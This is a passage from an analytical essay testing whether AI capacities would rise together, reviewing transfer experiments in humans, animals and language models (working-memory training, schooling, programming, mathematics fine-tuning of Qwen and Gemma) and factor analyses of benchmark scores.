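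## Experiments that train one ability and measure others

The correlations behind g come from studies that didn't try to change anyone's abilities, so they can't establish what happens to a system's other capacities when someone, perhaps an AI system, deliberately makes it better at designing AI. Those capacities may not change at all.

Experiments are better suited to the question. Researchers train one ability, then measure both it and an untrained one. Psychologists call an improvement in the untrained ability transfer, which is near if the untrained task resembles the trained one and far if it doesn't. The usual effect size is how much more the trained group improved than a control group, in standard deviations. At an effect size of 0.2, the average trained person outscores 58% of the control group, and at 0.8, 79%.

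### Working-memory training

If training one ability could raise the rest, working memory should be a good one to train. *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training* (Ni, Gathercole and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), and also with reading comprehension, mental arithmetic and school achievement.

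In *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014) tested whether working-memory training in third-grade classrooms would improve more than the trained skill. Over an average of 17 half-hour sessions, 156 children did a computer exercise whose difficulty adapted to their performance, while 126 others did ordinary classwork. The trained children became much better at the exercise, and their performance on it correlated substantially with school achievement, other working-memory tests and teachers' ratings of their behaviour. But they gained hardly more than the other children on these measures, and the small extra gains were inconsistent.

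Scores on an exercise can correlate strongly with school marks even if training on the exercise doesn't improve those marks, because raising every child's score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

Larger collections of studies show the same pattern. In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 87 publications on working-memory training. According to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the effect was about 0.8 on tasks almost identical to the trained ones, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on average on verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic. The effect on nonverbal ability in adults was small but statistically significant, at 0.10, though *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives good reasons to distrust it. The five largest effects contributing to that figure came from groups of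 fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and nobody has explained why they fell.

*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) reviewed studies of healthy adults and separated the trained ability from the trained task more carefully. The training programmes averaged about 20 sessions.

| Measured after training | Comparisons | People | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
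|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks very similar to the training | 18 | 1,521 | 1.14 | 0.64 to 1.63 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 52 | 3,737 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | 33 | 2,729 | 0.007 | −0.105 to 0.118 |

Longer programmes worked no better, and neither did programmes that trained several abilities at once.

These figures don't quite show that working memory can improve without any benefit to intelligence, though they are often read that way. If training had enlarged a single resource on which both abilities depend equally, fluid intelligence should have risen by about as much as working memory, 0.18, which is outside the confidence interval. But if half of the gain had carried over, fluid intelligence would have risen by 0.09, which is inside it. Rodas and colleagues similarly note that working memory improved so little that any benefit to intelligence might be too small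 to detect.

The figures clearly show that people can improve enormously at a task while the ability it is supposed to measure barely changes. Most of what they learned was how to do the task. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* gives three possible reasons for a failure of transfer. The training may not have raised the underlying ability, the two abilities may be only weakly connected, or the tests may not match the theory. In the paper's experiment, working memory improved but reasoning by analogy didn't. The participants in the Rodas review were adults, so the review doesn't test mutualism, which predicts transfer while abilities are still developing.

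### Schooling

School is a much stronger treatment than twenty sessions of computer training, and it does raise test scores. From 1955 to 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some areas made the change earlier than others. Brinch and Galloway used these differences in timing to estimate the effect on the IQ scores of more than 100,000 men, whom the military tested at 19. Each extra year of school added 3.7 points on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

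An IQ score combines many tests, so it can rise because g has risen or because particular skills have. If schooling raised g by half a standard deviation, scores would rise by 0.4 standard deviations on a test with a g loading of 0.8 and by 0.2 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If schools instead taught particular skills, scores would rise on the tests that use those skills, regardless of their loadings.

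In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) looked for these patterns in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, all born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, all of which adjusted for IQ at 11. In the first, schooling affected later scores only through g; in the second, only through direct effects on individual tests; and in the third, in both ways.

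The model with only direct effects fitted best. More schooling was associated with higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on memory for passages of text. It was not associated with scores on the three tests of working memory (repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and recalling positions in space), which other research links closely to g. This fits a finding Ritchie and colleagues cite that the quality of American children's schools affected their scores in mathematics and English but not their processing speed, working memory or reasoning.

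However, the evidence against an effect on g is weaker than the result suggests. The three models were almost identical on the standard measures of fit. The researchers ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises complexity, and the direct-effects model beat the mixed model by about 10 points. That lead shrank to less than 2 when they adjusted each test separately for IQ at 11. Nobody assigned these people to leave school at a particular age. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that any effect on g might have faded over almost 60 years, and they recommend repeating the analysis with people in midlife.

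An improvement on seven tests out of ten is still fairly broad, but schools teach many things, so it doesn't mean that gains in one ability caused gains in the others. Supporting the premise that AI capacities will rise together would take evidence more like a pupil studying only programming and becoming good at history.

### Learning to program

Researchers have taught people to program and then measured their other skills. These studies are the closest human test of the premise, because programming is the standard example of a self-amplifying capacity.

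*Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021) reviews research on whether learning to program improves other cognitive skills. The largest synthesis, by Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), covers 539 effects from 105 studies. Each study compared students who learned to program with a control group, using performance tests rather than self-reports. The average effect was 0.75 on programming skill and 0.47 on other cognitive skills. Among the other skills, the largest gains, between 0.37 and 0.73, were in creative thinking, mathematics, reasoning, spatial skills and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The lowest average effect for any type of skill was −0.02.

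Taken at face value, these figures are the best human evidence for the premise. Other skills improved more than 60% as much as programming skill did, whereas working-memory training had no measurable effect on fluid intelligence.

The effect seems too large, though. It is nearly twice the effect of an extra year of school on IQ in Norway. The tests and age groups differ, but it would still be surprising if a programming course improved general thinking more than a year of every subject. The designs of the studies probably explain part of the size of the effect. Some studies didn't assign students at random, so the students who learned to program may have differed from the others in ways that affected their progress. Effects also tend to be smaller in randomised experiments whose control group gets some form of teaching. The reviews also differ on creative thinking. In 2000, Liao pooled 22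 studies and found an effect of −0.13 on it, but it was among the skills that gained most in the 2019 synthesis.

Scherer and colleagues conclude only that learning to program is associated with improvements in other skills, and they stress that teachers have to teach for transfer. They explain why some skills improve more than others with Thorndike and Woodworth's 1901 theory that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Programming and mathematical modelling both require people to break a problem into parts, represent the parts in symbols and apply a procedure. Reading comprehension has less in common with programming. The theory closely resembles Thomson's sampling theory of g, and if it is right, we should expect training in AI design to help more with science than with diplomacy.

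### The Flynn effect

IQ scores in rich countries rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who did much to document it. Although it wasn't a designed experiment, it shows what can happen when some mental abilities grow across a whole population.

The economist Robin Hanson used the Flynn effect against the argument for an intelligence explosion. He objected that the argument's conclusion, that machines and people will become vastly more intelligent, is too weak to be interesting, because the Flynn effect and cultural development would eventually lead there without any loop of self-improving machines. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. At three IQ points per decade, the Flynn effect would add 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive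 today, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse, which is the size of gap Chalmers means by AI++. He granted that economic and cultural development might be more powerful than the Flynn effect, and that over the last 100,000 years they may even have produced a gap of that size in what communities can do. But Hanson also expected growth to speed up enough to repeat this within centuries, and Chalmers found no argument for such an enormous acceleration.

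Chalmers is right about the timescale, but both of them treat the rise in IQ scores as a rise in intelligence, which psychologists have questioned. In 2013, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier pooled the evidence on which tests had improved most. As Ritchie and colleagues report, the abilities that rose tended to be those with lower loadings on g. A rise in g alone would produce the opposite pattern. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that longer compulsory schooling may be one cause of the rise in scores, since in their data schooling also raised scores without seeming to raise g.

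This suggests that most of the increase was in narrower abilities, but it doesn't prove that g stood still. If g rose by 0.2 standard deviations, scores would rise by 0.16 on a test with a g loading of 0.8 and by 0.08 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If people's growing familiarity with the second kind of test added another 0.5, that test would show a much larger gain despite its lower loading. If most of the increase was in narrower abilities, another 300 years of it might produce people who score 90 points higher on IQ tests without being nearly that much better at everything else.

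The Flynn effect gives little support to the premise that correlated abilities rise together. Abilities that correlate positively among people of the same generation rose by quite different amounts from one generation to the next.

### Training language models on mathematics

Similar experiments are easier with AI models because researchers can copy a model, train the copy on one subject, and compare it with the original on any number of tests. Modern language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as reaching the correct answer.

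In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the last two methods. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized pretrained model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, limited to those with correct answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. The reinforcement-trained copy improved on all twelve benchmarks, including four in mathematics. The best imitation-trained copy also improved greatly at mathematics, but it got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two methods among more than twenty models that other developers had released.

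This seemed to support the premise, at least with reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size. They used Huan's mathematics problems but a wider range of tests. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after training on mathematics.

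| Benchmark | Qwen, imitation (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen, reinforcement (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen, imitation (Cheng and colleagues) | Qwen, reinforcement (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma, imitation (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma, reinforcement (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +24.6 | +27.4 | +12.2 | +11.9 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | −10.6 | +5.9 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
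| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +13.7 | +4.9 | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +57.9 | +54.7 | +7.5 | +11.8 | −19.7 | −4.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −44.2 | −6.6 | −45.4 | −1.2 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −35.8 | −6.7 | −61.2 | −1.0 |

Both teams found that training Qwen on mathematics by reinforcement learning also improved its programming and science. In the newer study, however, the same training made Qwen worse at following instructions and at spotting false answers. Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and declined on six, while Gemma improved on four and declined on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other declined. Gemma had less improvement to transfer, since its mathematics scores rose by only about 2 points on average, compared with 12 for Qwen.

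Imitation harmed other abilities the most. In Cheng's experiment, it raised Qwen's mathematics scores by 26 points on average, more than twice as much as reinforcement did, but Qwen's scores fell on ten of the other 14 benchmarks and Gemma's fell on all 14. Cheng and colleagues suspect that imitation worked better for Qwen because the solutions came from a larger Qwen model. The effect on other abilities therefore depended as much on the method and source of the training as on how much mathematics the model learned.

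Some of these changes probably don't reflect changes in ability. On the planning benchmark, Huan and colleagues measured the original Qwen model at 10.7%, while Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3%. After reinforcement learning, the two versions scored almost the same, 65.4% and 66.1%. Most of the improvement in Huan and colleagues' study therefore seems to come from the very low starting score, and a model can score that low because its answers are in a form the test doesn't accept. This affects the study's main measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, the result was about 80%, but it would be about 15% without the planning benchmark.

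The same problem can exaggerate losses. After imitation training, both models in Cheng's study scored exactly zero on a yes-or-no test of spotting false answers. Random guessing would get about half right, so the models had almost certainly stopped giving a plain yes or no. That is a real failure for users, but it doesn't show that the models can no longer tell true from false.

### Why training on mathematics can help or hurt

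Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to how much each changes the model internally. Reinforcement learning generally shifted the model's internal representations and word choices less than imitation did. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all their results. The two copies differed most in performance on tasks that need little reasoning, yet their average shifts in representations on those tasks were almost the same (36.9 for reinforcement and 38.2 for the better imitator).

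Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on the methods a model uses. They asked the Qwen model 240 questions, 16 times each, before and after reinforcement learning, and had another AI model sort the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training made the model rely more on some methods and less on others. About 13% of the later answers used a method that hadn't appeared among the 16 earlier answers to the same question, so some rare methods may also have become common.

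Their mathematical model shows how this can either help or harm performance on another task. Suppose that, before training, an AI model approaches a planning problem with strategy A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Only B and D work, so the model picks a working strategy 40% of the time. In the idealised version of the theory, reinforcement learning on mathematics keeps only the strategies rewarded on the most similar mathematics problems, in their original proportions. If A and B survive, the model picks a working strategy 30/70 of the time, or about 43%. If B and D survive, it always does. If A and C survive, it never does. Equal progress in mathematics could therefore have any of these effects on planning, depending on whether the same strategies are rewarded in both subjects.

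Reinforcement training can harm a model's tool use. In one test, a model has to write a single command for another program. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model wrote the right command and stopped. The reinforcement-trained version wrote the same command, but then made up the program's reply and repeated the command, so it failed the question.

The theory also gives reason to doubt that the trained ability itself grew. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 25. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model solved 25 and the original 23. Differences of two problems are too small to support a firm conclusion. Still, some of the apparent growth in an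 ability may come from a model doing more reliably what it could already do, and that kind of improvement could run out sooner than growth in the ability itself.

To support the premise, transfer must also continue as the trained capacity grows. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's progress over 200 training steps, then trained it for another 150. The mathematics scores stayed close to the predictions. The programming and planning scores were harder to predict, so a developer who saw early transfer to these subjects couldn't be confident it would continue at the same rate.

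### Which way transfer runs

Training one ability can improve another without the reverse being true, and a correlation between the two cannot show this. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes experiments in which a small Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on problems in one of four subjects: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics. Training on other subjects helped science somewhat but hardly helped logic or puzzles, which improved mainly when the model practised them directly. Measuring only mathematics would therefore have exaggerated how widely the training transferred.

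This matters because the premise requires transfer from design ability to other capacities. Programming is closer to design ability than mathematics is. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its score on competition programming rose to 30.2%, compared with 23.6% after mathematics alone and 21.0% for the original model. Its mathematics and planning also improved further, but it remained worse than the original model at using tools and following instructions. The gains were mostly in subjects with definite answers that reward long chains of reasoning.

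When a model improves at mathematics after training on programming, the improvement may have another source. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger "teacher" model's judgement of them. Small models trained only on programming or science questions generally became better at mathematics. But the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject, and the small models gained some mathematical ability even from questions about following instructions. They were apparently learning mathematics from the teacher, so this is weak evidence that programming practice itself improves mathematics.

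More general habits can also transfer. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), researchers used mathematics to train models to make better use of a teacher's feedback over several turns. The models' first attempts at programming problems were no better than before, but the models improved more after receiving feedback. This skill could matter more than knowledge of any one subject, because a system that learns better from correction could improve at many things, though it would still need someone or something to correct it.

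Within mathematics, transfer can be large. The models in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their success rate on MATH500, a standard problem set not used in training, rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement. Because the starting rate was so low, part of the gain may again come from learning to give a complete answer.

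### How the human and AI results compare

Training people or models on one task usually helps most with similar tasks. Twenty sessions of memory exercises greatly improve people's performance on very similar exercises, and reinforcement learning on mathematics helps some models with programming and science. Far transfer, meaning improvement on dissimilar tasks, is less dependable. Working-memory training does little or nothing for fluid intelligence, and schooling seems to improve particular skills more than g. Learning to program may be an exception, if better experiments confirm its effects.

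Losses are much more common in the AI studies. Fine-tuning adjusts the same network that a model uses for everything else, so it can damage other abilities, whereas a student who takes a programming course rarely forgets how to follow instructions. These losses are worse for the premise than a lack of transfer, because valued capacities could fall as design ability rises. But developers can work on the problem, for example by adding instruction-following examples to the training when they notice that mathematics training has damaged instruction following.

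That possibility limits what we can learn from the experiments about the most advanced systems, whose developers train them on many subjects together. When such a system improves at both mathematics and medicine, it is hard to tell whether one helped the other or the developer trained both. The experiments isolate one subject, but only after pretraining has exposed the model to nearly every subject. They therefore measure how a little extra mathematics training affects a model that already knows some medicine, not whether a system that had learned only mathematics would know any. The Qwen and Gemma models are also small by current standards, and a few hundred steps of training is far less than a leading developer would use.

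Fine-tuning is also only one way to raise design ability. A system could build a successor with a larger network or a better learning method, which might improve everything the successor later learns. None of these experiments tests that kind of change, which would be more like giving a child a better memory from birth than teaching the child one subject.

The premise also doesn't strictly require transfer. Design ability and valued capacities could rise together because each new system, or its developers, trained its successor in all of them. But such training is easier for some capacities than for others. The reinforcement learning in these experiments relied on problems whose answers a computer could check. A computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it may take decades to find out whether a peace settlement has worked.

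## Evidence for general intelligence within and between animal species

If mental abilities also correlate in other animals, the positive manifold can't depend on language, schooling or anything else unique to people. That would make it somewhat more plausible that abilities will rise together in machines. Some researchers test many individuals of one species to see whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. Other researchers compare species in the same way. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call a general factor within a species g and one across species G.

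Abilities can correlate across species (G) without correlating among the animals within each species (g), and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three species average 1, 5 and 9 on a memory task, and also 1, 5 and 9 on a tool task. The correlation across species is perfect, yet within each species the animals with the best memories may be no better than the rest at using tools. If the tool-task averages were 9, 5 and 1 instead, the correlation across species would be −1, even if the two abilities were positively correlated within each species. Similarly, IQ and happiness correlate across nations but not across individuals. Only G compares differently built minds, and AI systems can differ from each other as much as species do, so G is more relevant than g to the capacity-correlation premise.

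### Differences between individuals

Most of the evidence for g in animals comes from mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including telling odours apart, navigating a water maze and learning to fear a signal. They chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* recounts that mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and that a single factor explained 38% of the differences between the mice.

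A mouse that is bold or physically fit might do better on every task without being a better learner. Matzel's group checked for this in 2006 by taking 21 other measurements of 43 mice. According to Burkart and colleagues, general activity, strength, balance and direct measures of fear didn't explain g. The better learners did explore more, but an anxiety-reducing drug made mice explore more without improving their learning. Two small experiments found that working-memory training raised g in mice, mainly by improving their attention. Much larger studies in humans found little or no such effect, so the mouse result is weak evidence until it is replicated.

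Burkart and colleagues point out that g explains about 40% of the variance in people too, which makes mice look remarkably like us. But the comparison is misleading, because the share depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. Rearranging the formula for the first principal component shows that if it explains a share V of the variance in k tests, their average correlation can be at most

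(kV − 1)/(k − 1).

The table applies this formula to Matzel's mice, on the assumption that the 38% refers to a principal component, as is usual in mouse studies. It also covers the rhesus macaques and wild New Zealand robins that Burkart and colleagues review, the pheasants in *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, and the fish that Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) tested in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*.

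| Animals | Number of tasks | Variance explained by first component | Variance explained if tasks were uncorrelated | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Mice | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Robins | 6 | 34% | 17% | 0.21 |
| Pheasants | 4 | 35% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Cleaner fish | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | 0.08 |

The first component explains almost the same share of the variance in the mice and the fish, but the fish showed no positive manifold. The robins' figure is also weaker evidence for general intelligence than it looks, because in a sample of 16 birds, chance correlations among six unrelated tasks would typically produce a first component that explains about a third of the variance. *Wild psychometrics*, the robin study, describes most of the correlations as weak and not significant.

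Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* by pooling correlations between pairs of tasks. The average of the 555 correlations was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. In broad human batteries, where g explains 40% to 50% of the variance, the average correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Performance on one task therefore predicts about 3% of the variance on another in animals, compared with 16% to 25% in people. Poirier and colleagues conclude that the support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

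Even 0.185 may be too high because of publication bias. Many of these studies had fewer than 20 animals, according to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*. With 20 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate the correlations.

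Noisy tests have the opposite effect, lowering the measured correlations between tasks. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) pooled data on how consistently animals perform when retested. Troisi (2021) reports the resulting repeatability as 0.15 to 0.28, meaning that lasting differences between individuals account for only about a fifth of the variance in scores. If two tasks each have a repeatability of 0.25, their measured correlation can't exceed 0.25, and a measured value of 0.185 would imply a true correlation of 0.74. At a repeatability of 0.15, the implied correlation would be above 1, which is impossible, so this calculation isn't a reliable way to combine the two sets of figures. Still, the low average correlation may be due as much to the tests as to the animals. Even in people, the seven short tests in the UK Biobank correlated at only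 0.23 on average.

Research on apes also shows how easily a study can miss g. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of physical and social problems to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no general factor in either group. Other researchers later gave 13 of the battery's 16 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor that was partly heritable and stable over two years. Burkart and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to statistical method, since Herrmann's team had assigned tasks to separate domains in advance. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports one in pigeons.

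The clearest exception is the cleaner fish, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger ones. Aellen and colleagues tested 69 of them on reversing a learned preference, swimming round a barrier to reach food, and choosing the plate with more squares on it. The correlations between the three tasks were 0.03, −0.05 and −0.14. Cleaner fish can learn well, and have outperformed primates in some tasks that resemble their natural feeding. Aellen and colleagues therefore argue that a positive manifold isn't an automatic result of how brains work, and may require the much larger brains of mammals and birds. Three tasks and one species are weak evidence for such a broad claim. With 69 fish, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.24, so the true value of any one of them could be weakly positive, though it would be a coincidence if all three were.

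### Differences between species

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of laboratory experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as working food off a bent wire, choosing which of several crossed strings leads to a reward, and remembering where somebody hid food. Because laboratories had used different procedures, the researchers only ranked genera against each other within the same procedure. They then fitted the model

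Z = θ + η + ε,

where Z is how well a genus performs in a procedure, θ is its general ability, η is any special strength or weakness it has on that kind of problem, and ε is error. None of the special strengths or weaknesses was statistically significant. With θ alone, the model correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85%. Great apes had the best general scores.

Burkart and colleagues list this result in a table as 85% of the variance, but it is the percentage of predictions that were correct, and guessing would get half of them right. The researchers also tested the general scores on the same comparisons they had used to fit them. Eight of the 24 genera appear in only one procedure, so the model could place each of them wherever it fitted best. Stronger support comes from Burkart and colleagues' comparison of these scores with results from a separate set of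 self-control experiments. Among the primates that had both, general ability accounted for 66% of the variance in self-control.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used reports of what primates do outside tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of innovation, learning from others, tool use and extracting hidden food, and added published records of deception. They covered 62 species and adjusted the counts because scientists watch some species much more than others. The ten correlations between the five measures were all positive, from 0.51 to 0.74, and the first component explained 65% of the variance. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, reported a similar figure of 62%, but they used largely the same data, so their result isn't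 independent confirmation.

These correlations are much higher than those within species, partly because averaging over a species removes much of the noise in individual behaviour. Lemurs also differ from chimpanzees far more than one chimpanzee differs from another, and a wider range of ability raises correlations. So the figure of 65% across species doesn't mean that abilities are more tightly connected in a monkey than in a person.

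Studies of fewer, more similar species often find no G. *A Modular Mind?* reports on 99 apes and monkeys from seven species, whose scores on 17 tasks didn't fit a single general ability. In Herrmann's experiment, two-year-old children were about as good as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that Herrmann's team took this as evidence against general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues reply that when species are close in general ability, their specialities can hide any G. This seems reasonable, and these findings also count less against the premise because it requires other capacities to rise eventually, not at every small step.

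Birds are a more demanding test than another set of monkeys, because their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 300 million years ago and their brains have no layered cortex like ours. Burkart and colleagues report that bird species that innovate more also tend to use tools more, learn faster and have larger brains. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), a commentary on their review, argues that it still relies too heavily on mammals. Octopuses would be an even better test, because most of their neurons are in their arms and they evolved large brains separately from any vertebrate, but the studies that Burkart and colleagues tabulate include no cephalopods.

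### Other reasons why species might score alike

An animal's body and habits can affect its test scores as much as its cognitive ability does. Rats learn to find a hidden platform in a pool more easily than mice, but *Rodent models in neuroscience research* describes a study in which the difference disappeared in a dry maze. Rats often live near water, while mice avoid it. Deaner and colleagues argue that traits like these are unlikely to favour the same genus in nine different kinds of problem. They also excluded tasks that offered no reward.

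Their argument works less well for traits that help with many tasks at once, such as nimble hands. In the study by Reader and colleagues, the strongest correlation (0.74) was between tool use and extracting hidden food, both of which require nimble hands. Deception doesn't require them, but it still correlated with tool use at 0.58. Tool use is also concentrated in a few primates. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds*, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded cases among primates, so they have a large influence on any correlation that involves tool use.

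Related species share inherited traits, so 62 species provide far fewer than 62 independent pieces of evidence. If an ancestor of the great apes happened to become good at both tool use and deception, all its descendants might be good at both, and the two abilities would correlate even if nothing connected them. Reader and colleagues found that high general scores had evolved at least four times, in great apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins. Four separate cases are harder to explain by coincidence than one, but four is still a small number.

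Some critics accept the correlations but reject the conclusion. In a commentary on the review by Burkart and colleagues, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that animals have. Another commentary, by Arden and Zietsch (2017), is titled *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* suggests that an apparent g could arise because many tasks depend on associative learning (linking a signal with a reward or punishment), which is much narrower than intelligence. Most of the tasks in Matzel's battery depended on associative learning.

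### How far this bears on machines

The results for G give the premise some support that human data can't, because they suggest that abilities can rise together across brains that differ in size and structure, over a much wider range than the differences between people. Chalmers defines AI++ by the gap between a person and a mouse, and only comparisons between species include gaps that large. People are better than mice at planning, making tools, teaching and deceiving, but not at following a scent.

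Brain size may partly explain why abilities rise together across species. In 2007, Deaner and colleagues compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted species' general scores. The best predictors were overall brain size and the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, according to Grand Valley State University. If extra brain tissue can help with almost any problem, more of it should improve many abilities at once. An AI system might have a similar all-purpose resource, such as the size of its network.

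But natural selection also pushes abilities to rise together, and AI developers don't have to do the same. A monkey has to find food, avoid predators and get along with its group, and one that fails badly at any of these is unlikely to leave descendants. No such pressure would make a system that designs AI good at diplomacy as well. The animal data also don't measure the capacity that is supposed to amplify itself, the ability to design intelligent systems, because no animal has evolved to design brains.

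When evolution selects for one particular skill, it can produce a specialist. Burkart and colleagues cite birds that store food and remember unusually well where they put it, an ability that typically doesn't extend to other kinds of problem. A developer who rewards a system only for writing better code may be selecting in a similarly narrow way.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g doesn't measure how general any one member of a population is. An absence of g in machines therefore wouldn't show that they lacked general ability, either.

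## Correlations among the abilities of AI models

Researchers can run the same kind of analysis on AI models, with models in place of people or animals and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in place of mental tests. These studies bear more directly on the premise than any work on humans or monkeys, because the premise is about AI systems. They find even higher correlations than the human studies do. However, several peculiarities of AI models as a population raise the correlations.

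### From three factors to one

Ryan Burnell and colleagues carried out the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Because the three factors overlapped a good deal, Burnell's team could have put a general factor above them, as Carroll did with human abilities. Their factor model fitted the data poorly, which they attributed to having so few AI models.

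In the same year, David Ilić claimed that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in language models' scores. The figure fell to 66% when he revised the work with the psychologist Gilles Gignac. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and 12 tests, including arithmetic problems, history passages, medical knowledge and predicting how an everyday scene continues. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99. Besides the general factor, Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower ones, borrowed from theories of human intelligence, but they found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

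Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac counts practised skill as achievement rather than intelligence, and they left open which of the two the factor measures. The distinction matters to the premise that AI capacities will rise together, because achievement in many practised subjects is weak evidence of ability in subjects that nobody has practised.

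Later studies also found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first principal component explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, but also two further components larger than chance would produce.

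| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, as summarised by Kearns | 29 | 27 | 33% of the shared variance | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.73 |
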